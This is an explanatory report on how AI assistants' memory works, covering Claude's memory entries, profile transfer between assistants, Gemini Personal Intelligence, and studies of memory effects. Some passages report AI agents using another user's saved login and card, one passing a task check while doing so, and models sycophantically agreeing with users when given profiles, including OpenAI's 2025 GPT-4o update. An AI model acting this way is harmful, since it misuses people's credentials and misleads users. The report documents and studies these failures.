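Suppose the dinner host tells Claude that they can't stand jazz. Claude can save this immediately and use it in a conversation the host opens five minutes later. The host doesn't have to ask, although saying "remember this" also works. The entries are short files that the user can read, edit or delete in the settings. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company that has changed its name. The user corrects one file, and Claude has the right name in every later conversation.

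Claude may not save the remark about jazz. According to the help page, it keeps details such as the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, and how they like Claude to communicate. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the memory as focused on work, so a taste in party music might not be included.

Search uses the original conversations instead. A user on a paid plan can ask, "What did we discuss about the dinner party?", and Claude retrieves relevant passages from old chats. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a step where the model uses another program, and the answer links to the chats it drew on. Search can recover details that an entry leaves out, such as that the host was talking about dinner parties. But the entry is more useful on Friday, when the host asks for music without mentioning any earlier chat.

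Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention only that Claude reads and updates the entries during conversations. Anthropic doesn't explain how much of the memory enters each conversation.

### The change of system in July 2026

The current design is Anthropic's third in about a year. From 11 August 2025, some paying users could ask Claude to search their past chats, but Claude carried nothing over unless they asked. In September, companies and other teams got automatic memory. It summarized a user's conversations, updated the summary every 24 hours and used it in every new chat outside a project. Individual subscribers began to get automatic memory in October, and free users got it in March 2026.

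On 10 July 2026, Anthropic began replacing the daily summary with separate entries. Only a small number of organizations still have the summary. In the August version of its help page, Anthropic told users who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move that they could export their old memory until 9 September and paste it back into Claude, pointing out what was missing.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, but no new model on 10 July. A user whose memory moved between the two releases could have been using the same model before and after. In that case, the weights $\theta$ in $y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$ stayed the same, but the system supplied different text $p$. If the old summary mentioned the dislike of jazz and the new entries didn't, Claude could start recommending Miles Davis. Pasting one sentence back would fix this.

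The notice shows that Anthropic expected some gaps, but the company hasn't published how many users had them or how much their answers changed.

### Projects, incognito chats and sensitive topics

Claude can have quite different information about the same person depending on where they chat. A project is a workspace that groups related chats and files. An incognito chat never appears in the user's history. The user can also switch memory off for a single chat, but only before sending the first message.

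| Where the user types | Entries Claude can use | Where it saves new ones | Can a later search find the chat? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | the account's and, by default, those from projects | the account | yes |
| Chat in a project | that project's and, by default, the account's | the project | only from the same project |
| Chat with memory off | none | nowhere | yes, if it is outside a project |
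| Incognito chat | none | nowhere | no |

A chat with memory off is therefore less private than it may seem. If the host complains about a guest in one, Claude saves no entry, but in another conversation it can still find the complaint by searching past chats.

Anthropic has also changed what passes between projects and other chats. In September 2025, its *Bringing memory to teams at work* presented each project's separate memory as a safeguard that kept sensitive conversations contained. The separation was still complete at the end of August 2026, but Claude can now use a project's entries in ordinary chats unless the user turns off a setting on the project's page. Someone who plans a surprise party in a project might see the party mentioned in an ordinary chat while their partner is looking at the screen.

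By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive information such as a user's health, religion, politics or ethnicity, so a user with a gluten allergy has to mention it each time they want recipes. Users can turn on a setting that lets Claude save such information, but it applies only to what they say from then on. If they turn it off, Claude removes the sensitive entries. Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks.

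These rules make gaps in a profile hard to interpret. If no entry mentions food, the user may have no dietary restrictions, or may have repeatedly explained an allergy while the setting was off.

### Deleting a conversation

Under the daily summary, when a user deleted a chat, the information taken from it disappeared from the summary within 24 hours. The new entries remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, as ChatGPT's saved memories did. If the host deletes Monday's conversation, Claude may still avoid jazz on Friday. To prevent this, the host must also delete the entry, which is possible only while memory is on. If the host deletes only the entry, Claude can still find the remark by searching Monday's chat.

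The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that saving during the chat also removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided that the exchange wasn't worth keeping. Under the old system, someone who regretted a conversation could delete it before the next daily update, but now the entry may exist before the conversation is over.

Users can also pause or reset the whole memory. Pausing keeps the entries but stops Claude from using them, and Claude never goes back to add conversations held during the pause. Resetting permanently deletes every entry, including those in projects.

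### Copying a profile into another assistant

A user who leaves ChatGPT for Claude can transfer a stored profile. Anthropic offered instructions for this in September 2025, and Google added a similar feature to Gemini on 26 March 2026. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* describes Google's approach as borrowed from Anthropic. The article links Anthropic's version to criticism of an OpenAI military deal, at a time when ChatGPT users were already looking for alternatives.

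The move to Claude has four steps:

1. The user copies a prompt from Claude's settings into the old assistant. It asks for every stored memory and anything else learned from past conversations, with dates where possible and in the user's own words. It also asks the assistant not to summarize or omit anything.
2. The old assistant answers with a description of the user.
3. The user pastes the description into a box in Claude, after removing anything they would rather not share.
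4. Claude extracts what it treats as key information and saves it as separate entries, which the user can review.

Gemini's version differs mainly in the last step. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini puts the pasted text in a new chat and saves the details for later conversations.

In March 2026, the blogger DeepakNess (2026) gave Claude's export prompt to Gemini, which returned a list of dated entries. One recorded that the blogger owned a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer, with accessories. Another recorded a request for help with a program for automating tasks. DeepakNess hadn't realized that Gemini saved such things.

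A list like this can be incomplete or wrong because a language model writes it. The prompt ends by asking whether the list is complete, but the same model answers. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT what it remembered, it left out most of what it had stored, though the export prompt is much more specific than their question and may do better. Users leaving Claude can avoid the problem by copying the entries from its settings, which Anthropic says show the memory exactly as Claude sees it.

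Google also accepts complete chat histories. The user downloads the history from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini as a compressed file of up to 5 gigabytes. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026), a product manager at Google, writes that users can then search their old conversations and continue them in Gemini. Unlike a pasted list of notes, the upload includes the conversations the notes came from. Google saves the imported chats in the user's activity record and uses that data to improve its services, including by training AI models. In spring 2026, neither kind of import was available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

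### What gets lost in the move

This method works between companies because both models can read ordinary language. ChatGPT's cached states would be useless to Claude, and trained user information is hard to move even within one family of models. *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, copied users' adapters to an updated model. The adapters still loaded, but they tagged films 7.2 percentage points less accurately than the old personal models, and the results were worse for 18 of 19 users. Researchers have transferred user vectors between two models, but the transfer worked only weakly and required training a new network to translate them. A person can therefore take only the text part of a user model to a competitor today.

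Anthropic warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work and may not always incorporate what the user imports. For example, a dislike of jazz could be in ChatGPT's profile of the user and in the list the user pastes into Claude, but not become an entry in Claude's memory.

The list also contains conclusions without the records behind them. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to such conclusions when circumstances change. Its example is the entry "my important contacts are Ana, Ben, and Chloé", which a model worked out from a calendar. The user had defined an important contact as someone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. If the user changes that definition, the entry may become wrong even though no calendar record has changed.

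The researchers split the share of correct answers about changed items into three parts:

$$\text{share correct} = (1-m)\,r + m\,a$$

Here $m$ is the share of changes that the memory fails to detect. Among the changes it detects and recalculates, $r$ is the share recalculated correctly. Among the rest, $a$ is the share of answers that are correct anyway. After users redefined their terms, a memory that never detected the change was right 7.5 percent of the time. One that detected nearly every change did no better, at 6.7 percent, because the model usually calculated the new answer incorrectly.

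Each of the four open-weight models recalculated at most 25 percent of these items correctly, while an exact program got at least 91 percent right. A Claude model that could see all the relevant records came close to the exact program. When a different model wrote the memory, most of the items that then failed also depended on the user's definitions. So an imported list of important contacts reflects only the time it was made. To keep it current, the new assistant needs the user's definition and the calendar, and it has to be good at applying the definition to the calendar.

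The pasted text also doesn't identify its owner to the new assistant. If the host's partner pasted the host's list into their own Claude account, the partner would get the jazz-free recommendations.

### One profile read by different models

The new model may use the profile differently even if the text is unchanged. In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) gave 176 invented memory notes to three models from different families and asked each model the same questions about them. Other models then compared the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.73 for facts and 0.68 for how the answers handled the user's feelings. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't measure how well a model agrees with itself when it answers twice.

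They suspected that the disagreement came from ambiguous notes, such as "The deadline was moved, but only if the client signs off", which leaves it open whether the client has signed. But rewriting the notes to spell out such conditions raised factual agreement by only 0.009, which could easily be chance. Stating the user's emotions explicitly as well raised emotional agreement by 0.05 over the original notes, but this wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The disagreement may come mainly from the models rather than the wording, or the study may have been too small to detect the effect of better wording.

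The benchmark *HEART-Bench* (2026) gives clearer evidence that models differ in how well they use the same memories. Sixteen models chose what a particular person would do. Without memories of the person, three Gemini models averaged 25.8 percent on one set of questions and the other thirteen averaged 25.9 percent. With memories, the Gemini models led by 18 points. That lead was on questions whose answer options came from other companies' models, so it wasn't just the result of Gemini models favoring answers in their own style.

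*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) examined the writing of memory notes separately from the reading of them. Goyal and Ray created 48 artificial histories full of made-up codes, so that a model could answer questions only from the notes. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote notes on every history. Each model then answered 160 questions per history, once from its own notes and once from the other model's.

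| Model answering | Correct with its own notes | Correct with the other model's notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own because Qwen's were more complete. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6 percent of the necessary evidence and Llama's 64.5 percent. The models were less accurate when they relied on notes, and Goyal and Ray attribute about 80 percent of that loss to information that the notes omitted or garbled. Rewriting the notes in the style of the model reading them didn't help. A user who switches to a better assistant may therefore still be limited by the old assistant's notes.

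Access to the original conversations sometimes made it possible to repair the inherited notes. When a model tried to improve the notes without those conversations, it never reached 90 percent of what the reader achieved with its own notes. With the conversations available, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did because it always ran out of space before finishing. These results favour importing the chats along with the profile, as Gemini allows.

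When both models had to fill in the same fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, changing which model wrote the records changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. However, the researchers had designed those fields to fit the test, and similar fields may leave out other details, such as why someone hates jazz at dinner parties. The software company MacPaw has published a shared export format called Portable Memory, but Claude's and Gemini's instructions for importing memories still rely on pasted text.

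Both of Goyal and Ray's models are far weaker than the ones in today's assistants, and the histories were scripted facts instead of natural chats. So the losses would probably differ in size for Claude or Gemini.

Search has another weakness when a provider updates the embedding model that many search systems use to match passages. The model turns text into numbers, and numbers from two versions aren't comparable. Goyal and Ray found that accuracy rose by 11.9 points when they converted all the passages to a newer version, but by only 5 points when they converted half and searched the mixture, and the system gave no error message about the mismatch.

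The way a product arranges its notes about a user also affects its answers. *PersistBench* uses the term cross-domain leakage for cases where a memory from one part of the user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another, such as when a note about the user's religion affects advice about a mortgage. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, gave seven models the same memories either as one long list or grouped by domain. Their best grouping reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percent. Claude also groups memories by topic, so moving a plain list from another assistant into Claude could change how the memories affect answers, even if every fact stayed the same. However, the study didn't test Claude's memory system.

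When a provider updates its model, the new version receives the user's profile unchanged, but none of these experiments tested this with successive versions of Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic launched new models on five dates between 24 July and 7 October 2026. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends memory and chat search to help a new model adjust to a user's preferences, but warns that they can't fully reproduce the experience of using the old one. It also suggests that users ask Claude to reread the conversations they most appreciated and write instructions for itself, which gives the new model a written description of some of what they liked about the old one.

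## Gemini's retrieval from a user's Google account

Notes taken during conversations cover only what the user has told the assistant, but Google also holds email, photos and years of search history for many of its users. Since January 2026, its assistant, Gemini, has been able to use these records through Personal Intelligence. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, describes asking it about tyres for the family minivan while queuing at a tyre shop. Gemini suggested several options, including an all-weather set, and cited road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos. It also read the van's number plate from a picture.

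The feature started as a test for paying subscribers in the United States. It is off by default, and users choose which Google apps to connect. The first were Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search.

### Packing a selection into the context window

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical paper on the feature, explains why Gemini can't read all of a user's data at once. Gemini 3, the model at launch, had a context window of one million tokens, and a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's solution, called context packing, is to find the data relevant to a request, condense it and put the result in the context window.

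Gemini finds these pieces through tool calls to a search system that Google built for the purpose. The system uses dense retrieval, which matches texts by meaning instead of exact words. A search for restaurants can therefore find an email that mentions only "a table for two".

Google's main example is the request "Plan a list of restaurants for my upcoming trip that are near my hotel", which names neither the city nor the hotel. Gemini searches recent emails about the trip and finds the hotel reservation and the flight's arrival time. It also looks up places the user has saved and checks past restaurant reservations to learn what the user likes. It can also use photos, earlier Gemini chats, Search queries and YouTube history. Gemini then uses all this to list restaurants close to the hotel.

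Gemini can copy the hotel's address from the booking, but it has to infer the user's taste in food. The user will probably notice if the restaurants are in the wrong city, while mistakes about taste are harder to spot. For example, six bookings at a steakhouse might reflect the taste of the user's boss rather than the user's own.

### A different picture for each question

A standing profile puts the same notes before every question $q$. In Gemini's prompt $p$, the result of a search takes their place:

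$$p = [S(q, D_u) \parallel q]$$

Here $D_u$ stands for all the records in the account and $S$ for the process that searches and condenses them. Because $S$ depends on $q$, a question about restaurants and one about tyres produce different representations of the same user. According to Google's product page, Gemini also determines for each prompt whether personal information would help.

Suppose the dinner host tells Gemini on Monday that they dislike jazz, then asks it on Friday for party music. Gemini may find Monday's remark, but it may also find a receipt for a jazz festival in the host's email. Its suggestions will depend on which of these it retrieves and how much weight it gives to each. If Gemini relied on a stored profile, the host could look for the relevant line and correct it. But much of Gemini's picture of the host exists only while it prepares an answer, so a new email can change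 the next answer even if no one edits a stored note.

Some of Gemini's representation of the user lasts between questions. Google Photos groups pictures by face, and Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* describes guesses about the ages and locations of the people who appear most often. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) mentions "personalised insights" that Gemini generates from past chats. If a user deletes an email or a photo, the change may take days to affect Gemini. This suggests that Gemini works partly from an index or derived data, although Google doesn't explain the delay.

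Little of this should end up in the model's weights. Google says it doesn't train Gemini directly on anyone's inbox or photo library. It does train on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped to produce them. Woodward says Google first filters or obscures personal data in the conversations, so that the model learns how to find a number plate without learning the number.

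### Whose taste a receipt records

Venkatachary's paper lists several errors. In one, Gemini finds a receipt for heavy metal tickets, infers that the user likes the music and suggests nearby concerts, but the user had bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother. Gemini can make the same mistake when a family shares a YouTube account or someone does research for a friend. Woodward adds the case of a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course.

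| What the account contains | What Gemini may conclude | What is true of the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A receipt for heavy metal tickets | Likes heavy metal | Bought a present for a brother |
| Hundreds of photos at a golf course | Loves golf | Goes there for a son |
| A receipt for the first book in a series | Would like the second book | Returned the first one the next day |
| Signs of a relationship | Would like a table for an anniversary dinner | Is no longer with that partner |

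Gemini can draw wrong conclusions about a user even when all these records are genuine. It finds them through the login, so the account is available in every new conversation, and its contents change the answers. But an account doesn't reliably identify one person. It holds records of what somebody bought, watched, received or photographed while signed in, for reasons that may involve someone else.

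Besides logging in, the user must select which face is theirs before Gemini can personalize answers from their Photos library. This doesn't prevent the golf error, because the user is in those pictures and Gemini is wrong only about their taste.

An account can also cover too little of a person's life. In March 2026, Google said Personal Intelligence didn't work with work or school accounts. Someone who booked business dinners through a work account and family dinners through a personal one would have seemed to eat out only with family. Google also warns that if a user asks for a summary of last month's activities, Gemini may have information about only a fraction of them.

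Gemini may miss changes in a user's life, such as a divorce or a death in the family. Years of emails about a marriage, for example, can outweigh a few about its end. Gemini also gets dates wrong, for instance by treating a graduate programme's deadline as past when it is still to come. When emails are ambiguous, it can mistake a mother for a grandmother or a sibling for a friend.

Google also gives examples of what it calls "tunnel vision", in which Gemini is right about the user but overestimates how much one interest should affect the answer. A user who loves coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them. Another asks what socks to buy and sees only running socks, because a marathon is coming up. Identifying the user better wouldn't prevent these errors. Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week* reports that, with the feature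 off, Gemini stopped working old details into unrelated answers.

### Tests with more than one user

People share AI accounts even though the products are designed for one user each. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared paid accounts, most of them for ChatGPT, and also interviewed 36 people. One interviewee knew of ten users on a single account, and three couldn't say how many there were. The survey included only people who shared accounts, so it doesn't show how common sharing is, and it focused on privacy and etiquette rather than the quality of the assistants' answers.

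So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested what AI agents do when their memory contains another person's login details, using a simulated set of apps with 99 users. When the agents searched a memory shared by all users, they often retrieved somebody else's login but rarely used it. The researchers then replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's, worded as if it were the user's. Seven models each used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. In one run with a different wording, an agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and still passed the official check for task completion.

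Naming the owner of each login prevented nearly all of this misuse. In 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes gave names, misuse occurred in 92 runs without names and 1 run with them. Misuse also nearly disappeared when the user's own login was in memory beside the other one. But when the researchers put the wrong owner's name on a login, much of the misuse came back.

The tests used passwords rather than tastes, and the harder one was meant to provoke mistakes, but they still help explain the heavy metal tickets. The name on the receipt correctly identifies the user as the buyer, but someone else is the listener. If it is the only concert receipt in the account, Gemini has no other record to weigh against it.

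Even when preferences are correctly labelled, an agent can still follow the wrong user's. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes agents that could see other users' preferences, each labelled with its source, and were told to treat the current user's as authoritative. In one case, the current user's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent followed the example of another user who had ordered the same drink hot. The paper presents this as one of a few selected failures, so it shows that the mistake can happen but not how often.

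Qian, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLM Agent Memory Using Biometrics*, try to identify the person instead of the account. Their system stores a numerical description $b_i$ of the owner's face or palm with each memory note $m_i$. When somebody asks a question, it takes a new description $b$ and searches only the notes that match closely enough:

$$\mathcal{M}^{\text{match}} = \{\, m_i : \text{sim}(b, b_i) \ge \tau \,\}$$

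Here $\text{sim}$ measures how similar the two descriptions are, and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity that counts as a match. In a test with ten simulated users of one assistant, the system gave better answers when the owner of the notes asked than when someone else did. The average gap in word overlap with the correct answer was up to 27 percentage points, depending on the set of faces.

A system like this could keep a partner who borrows the host's laptop from getting the host's recommendations. It wouldn't fix the concert suggestions, because the person asking did buy the tickets. The researchers assigned all the notes from a conversation to one owner in advance, whereas the records in a real account concern many people. Besides identifying who is asking, an assistant has to work out whom each record is about, which neither the login nor a face scan shows. None of these experiments tested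 Personal Intelligence.

### Changes since January 2026

Google has connected more sources to the feature and made it available in more places. In June, it reached Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant (Android Authority, *Gemini Live just got more personal with a memory upgrade*, 2026). In October, Google extended it to Android Auto, its software for cars. *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel* (Priyadarshini, 2026) mentions restaurant suggestions that match the user's preferences. But a passenger who asks where to have lunch would presumably get suggestions based on the driver's account.

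In November, Google added its Wallet app as a source, first in Gemini and then in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that Drive and the Gemini app would follow within weeks. People keep event tickets in Wallet, so tickets bought as a present for a brother could now leave a second misleading record there.

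In November, Google also introduced a page where users can check what Gemini remembers about them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, describes how the page sorts these details under headings such as relationships, work and interests. Users can edit or delete the details and see a history of changes. Google officially limits the page to paying adults in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

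With its Memory summary, Gemini has a standing profile of the user alongside its searches, much as ChatGPT and Claude do. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) describes the summary as a snapshot of what Gemini remembers from conversations. If it covers only that, it might omit a taste for heavy metal that Gemini inferred from a receipt, and the user would learn of the inference only when Gemini suggested concerts.

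### Google's answer to the errors

Google says users can correct Gemini's wrong guesses in the chat, for example by writing "I don't like golf". Gemini also tries to show which sources it used, so a user who sees a ticket receipt cited can explain whom the tickets were for. This works best for mistakes that are easy to see. If Gemini leaves a restaurant off a list because it guessed the user's taste wrongly, the user doesn't see the mistake and so can't correct it.

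After a user corrects Gemini, the records that caused the mistake, such as the hundreds of golf photos, remain in the library and can still outweigh the correction. Google's list of errors includes overlooked corrections. For example, a user says "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse. Google says this often happens with ambiguous prompts, and "usually" is somewhat ambiguous, but people do talk that way. The problem isn't limited to Gemini. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, one participant said an assistant kept changing code to fit the first requirement it had been given, until the participant started again in a new environment. The memory summary should help by giving the correction a fixed place, provided that Gemini gives one line there more weight than the photos.

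The other controls are broad. Users can regenerate an answer without personalization, turn personalization off for one chat or open a temporary chat. To make Gemini forget something from a connected app, Google tells them to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app. Disconnecting Gmail because of one receipt would also cut Gemini off from the hotel booking and everything else in Gmail. Deleting the receipt itself is more precise, but may not take effect for days.

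Google also promises more testing and tuning. The paper gives no figures for how often the errors occur, so outsiders can't tell from it whether they have become rarer since January. Tuning could make Gemini treat one receipt as weak evidence of taste, or tickets bought just before a brother's birthday as a possible present. But if nothing in the account mentions the birthday, Gemini would have to ask the user who the tickets were for.

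## How answers change when a stored profile is added or removed

A "Half Moon Bay" sign in ChatGPT's picture of Simon Willison's dog suggested that his stored profile had influenced the image. To measure such effects, researchers compare many answers given with and without a profile. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT's memory through its developer interface, so researchers create their own profiles and insert them into the context window.

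Most of these experiments measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Sycophancy is convenient to measure because a user's profile shouldn't affect whether a claim is true.

### Advice for people who were in the wrong

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used the researchers' chatbot, which ran GPT 4.1 Mini, in place of their usual assistants. The chatbot kept each student's exchanges in one continuous conversation, which grew to about 34,000 tokens on average.

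The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. They adapted these from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where readers had said yes. In one, a traveller with a European visa leaves a friend at an airport for 17 hours to sleep in a hotel. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o labelled an answer sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority of three human judges 81.5 percent of the time.

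Each model answered with no context, with a participant's whole conversation, and with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences distilled from that conversation. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with raw conversation | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
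| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

The changes are estimates of $\beta_1$ in a regression:

$$y = \beta_1 C + \beta_2 CU + \beta_3 CM + \beta_4 CL + \beta_5 CML + a_s + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 if the model had the context. $M$ and $L$ indicate whether the user is a man and whether the user is liberal, and $U$ is the user's rating of how well the model had guessed their personality. The term $a_s$ accounts for differences between the ten conflicts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. None of the terms describing the user was statistically significant, although 38 people are too few to rule out moderate differences.

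Artificial conversations of the same length that had nothing to do with any user raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of the effect of the raw conversations may therefore come from simply having a long conversation in the context window. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because 38 percent of the real conversations and 55 percent of the artificial ones made it produce gibberish and had to be dropped.

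For Claude, Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation. But the profile came with an instruction to work out the user's key personality traits and use them in the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. Their profiles also described personality, whereas many of ChatGPT's notes are about projects and plans.

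Some users in these conflicts were not clearly in the wrong. One asks whether it was wrong to suggest a hairnet to a friend whose hair keeps ending up in the food, and many people would say no. The rates without context are therefore hard to interpret. The changes between conditions are more informative because every condition used the same conflicts.

The same study tested whether models adapt political explanations to the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy on a topic such as immigration, with and without the participant's conversation. Participants rated how closely each answer matched their views on a four-point scale. On average, including the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings. Ratings improved only when the model could infer the participant's politics from the conversation. When that inference was very accurate, they rose by a quarter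 to half a point.

Participants gave the two answers different ratings in 48 percent of cases. The conversation may not have caused these differences, because a model may propose a different policy each time it answers, even if its input doesn't change. In one pair about elections, one answer proposed voter identification and the other proposed paper ballots.

### Notes compared with the conversation behind them

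Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, help to separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the instructions. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. Each model then answered a multiple-choice question on the subject with no context, with the full conversation, or with notes extracted by a commercial memory system. Developers can add these systems, called Mem0, MemOS and Zep, to their own assistants. The measure was

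$$\text{sycophancy} = \frac{\text{answers switched to the user's mistaken option}}{\text{questions answered correctly without context}}$$

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer in 5.7 percent of cases when given the full conversation, 18.1 percent when given Zep's notes, 34.3 percent with MemOS's and 41.2 percent with Mem0's. On science and medicine, it switched in 1.1 percent of cases with the conversation and at most 3.7 percent with notes. A model seems to have more room to adopt the user's view on moral questions, even though the researchers chose ones on which most people agree.

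The team also combined each kind of text with different prompts. These are the rates for moral questions:

| Text in the context window | Minimal prompt | Memory system's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |

Replacing the conversation with notes raised sycophancy by 10 to 15 points, while changing the prompt raised it by 4 to 9. The instruction alone therefore probably doesn't explain the large effect of Jain and colleagues' profiles.

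The notes that memory systems save omit most of the assistant's replies. If a user defends reading a partner's messages and the assistant objects, the memory system may save only the user's opinion. With Mem0's notes, the model was sycophantic at nearly the same rate whether the simulated assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). With Zep, which retains more of the assistant's side, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8 to 15.7 percent. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent. Summarizing both sides of the conversation instead of extracting notes lowered the sycophancy rate from 41.0 to 12.8 percent and slightly improved the model's recall of facts.

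Notes can also correct a model's answers. When the simulated users were right, the context corrected 72 to 87 percent of the models' wrong answers to moral questions.

### Personal details in the wrong place

A profile can also add irrelevant details to an answer, as in some of the Gemini errors that Google lists. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalisation and tests for it with 1,700 questions about 20 users. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, and others only seem related. Further questions test whether the model will accept a false claim or confirm a memory that it doesn't have.

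Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 on questions unrelated to the user. Higher scores mean fewer unnecessary personal details in the answers. It scored 77.6 with plain retrieval, 48.2 with the memory system Mem0, and 38.0 with another memory system, MemU. Across all the models and types of question, adding memory lowered scores by 26 to 61 percent.

A model without memory can't mention a user's hobbies unprompted, so it gets a nearly perfect score almost automatically. The test is harder for a model that has the information and must leave it out. Some of the systems tested were also poor at using memories when they should. On a separate recall test with GPT-4o-mini, MemOS scored 77.9 out of 100 and Mem0 scored only 6.1, yet Mem0 still brought in irrelevant details.

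Memory made answers more alike as well. For a set of $N$ answers to different questions about one interest, Hu and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and computed

$$S = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine is close to 1 for answers with similar meanings, so $S$ is low when the answers are repetitive. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 71.9 without memory to between 54 and 63 with it. For example, a user who likes hiking may find that every weekend suggestion involves a trail.

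*PersistBench* found that 18 models had a median failure rate of 53 percent on tests of whether memories affected answers about an unrelated part of the user's life, and 97 percent on tests of whether memories led to sycophancy. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users see such failures. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant memories. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires.

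### ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that led ChatGPT to flatter users, reinforce their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each seemed beneficial, including better use of memory and a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the post, memory made sycophancy worse "in some cases", but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

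OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of memory. It had started using past chats for paying users only two weeks before the update, so many of their profiles had recently become much longer. Its cautious wording is consistent with the results of Jain and colleagues, who found that the same kind of profile had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and no significant effect on GPT 5.1.

The update changed the model's weights, whereas the experiments change only the text in its context window. OpenAI dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt and then restoring the old weights, without deleting anyone's profile. How much a profile encourages agreement therefore depends partly on how the company trained the model.

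### Own profile or someone else's

If a profile changes an answer, the cause could be the information about this user or the presence of any profile at all. To tell these apart, an experimenter also has to give the model another user's profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition along with the usual ones. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each message designed to draw the model into agreeing when it shouldn't. The profile was a single paragraph, and the raw history was a conversation of about 32,000 tokens.

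The table shows Friday's request for dinner music under each of the four conditions. The last column gives the percentage-point change in how often the models agreed inappropriately.

| What the model is given | In the jazz example | Studies with this condition | Change for Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No profile | only Friday's request | Jain, Bensal, Hu, Bhattacharjee | baseline |
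| The user's own profile | "User dislikes jazz" | Jain, Bensal, Hu, Bhattacharjee | +7.0 |
| Another user's profile | "User collects jazz records" | Bhattacharjee | +0.3 |
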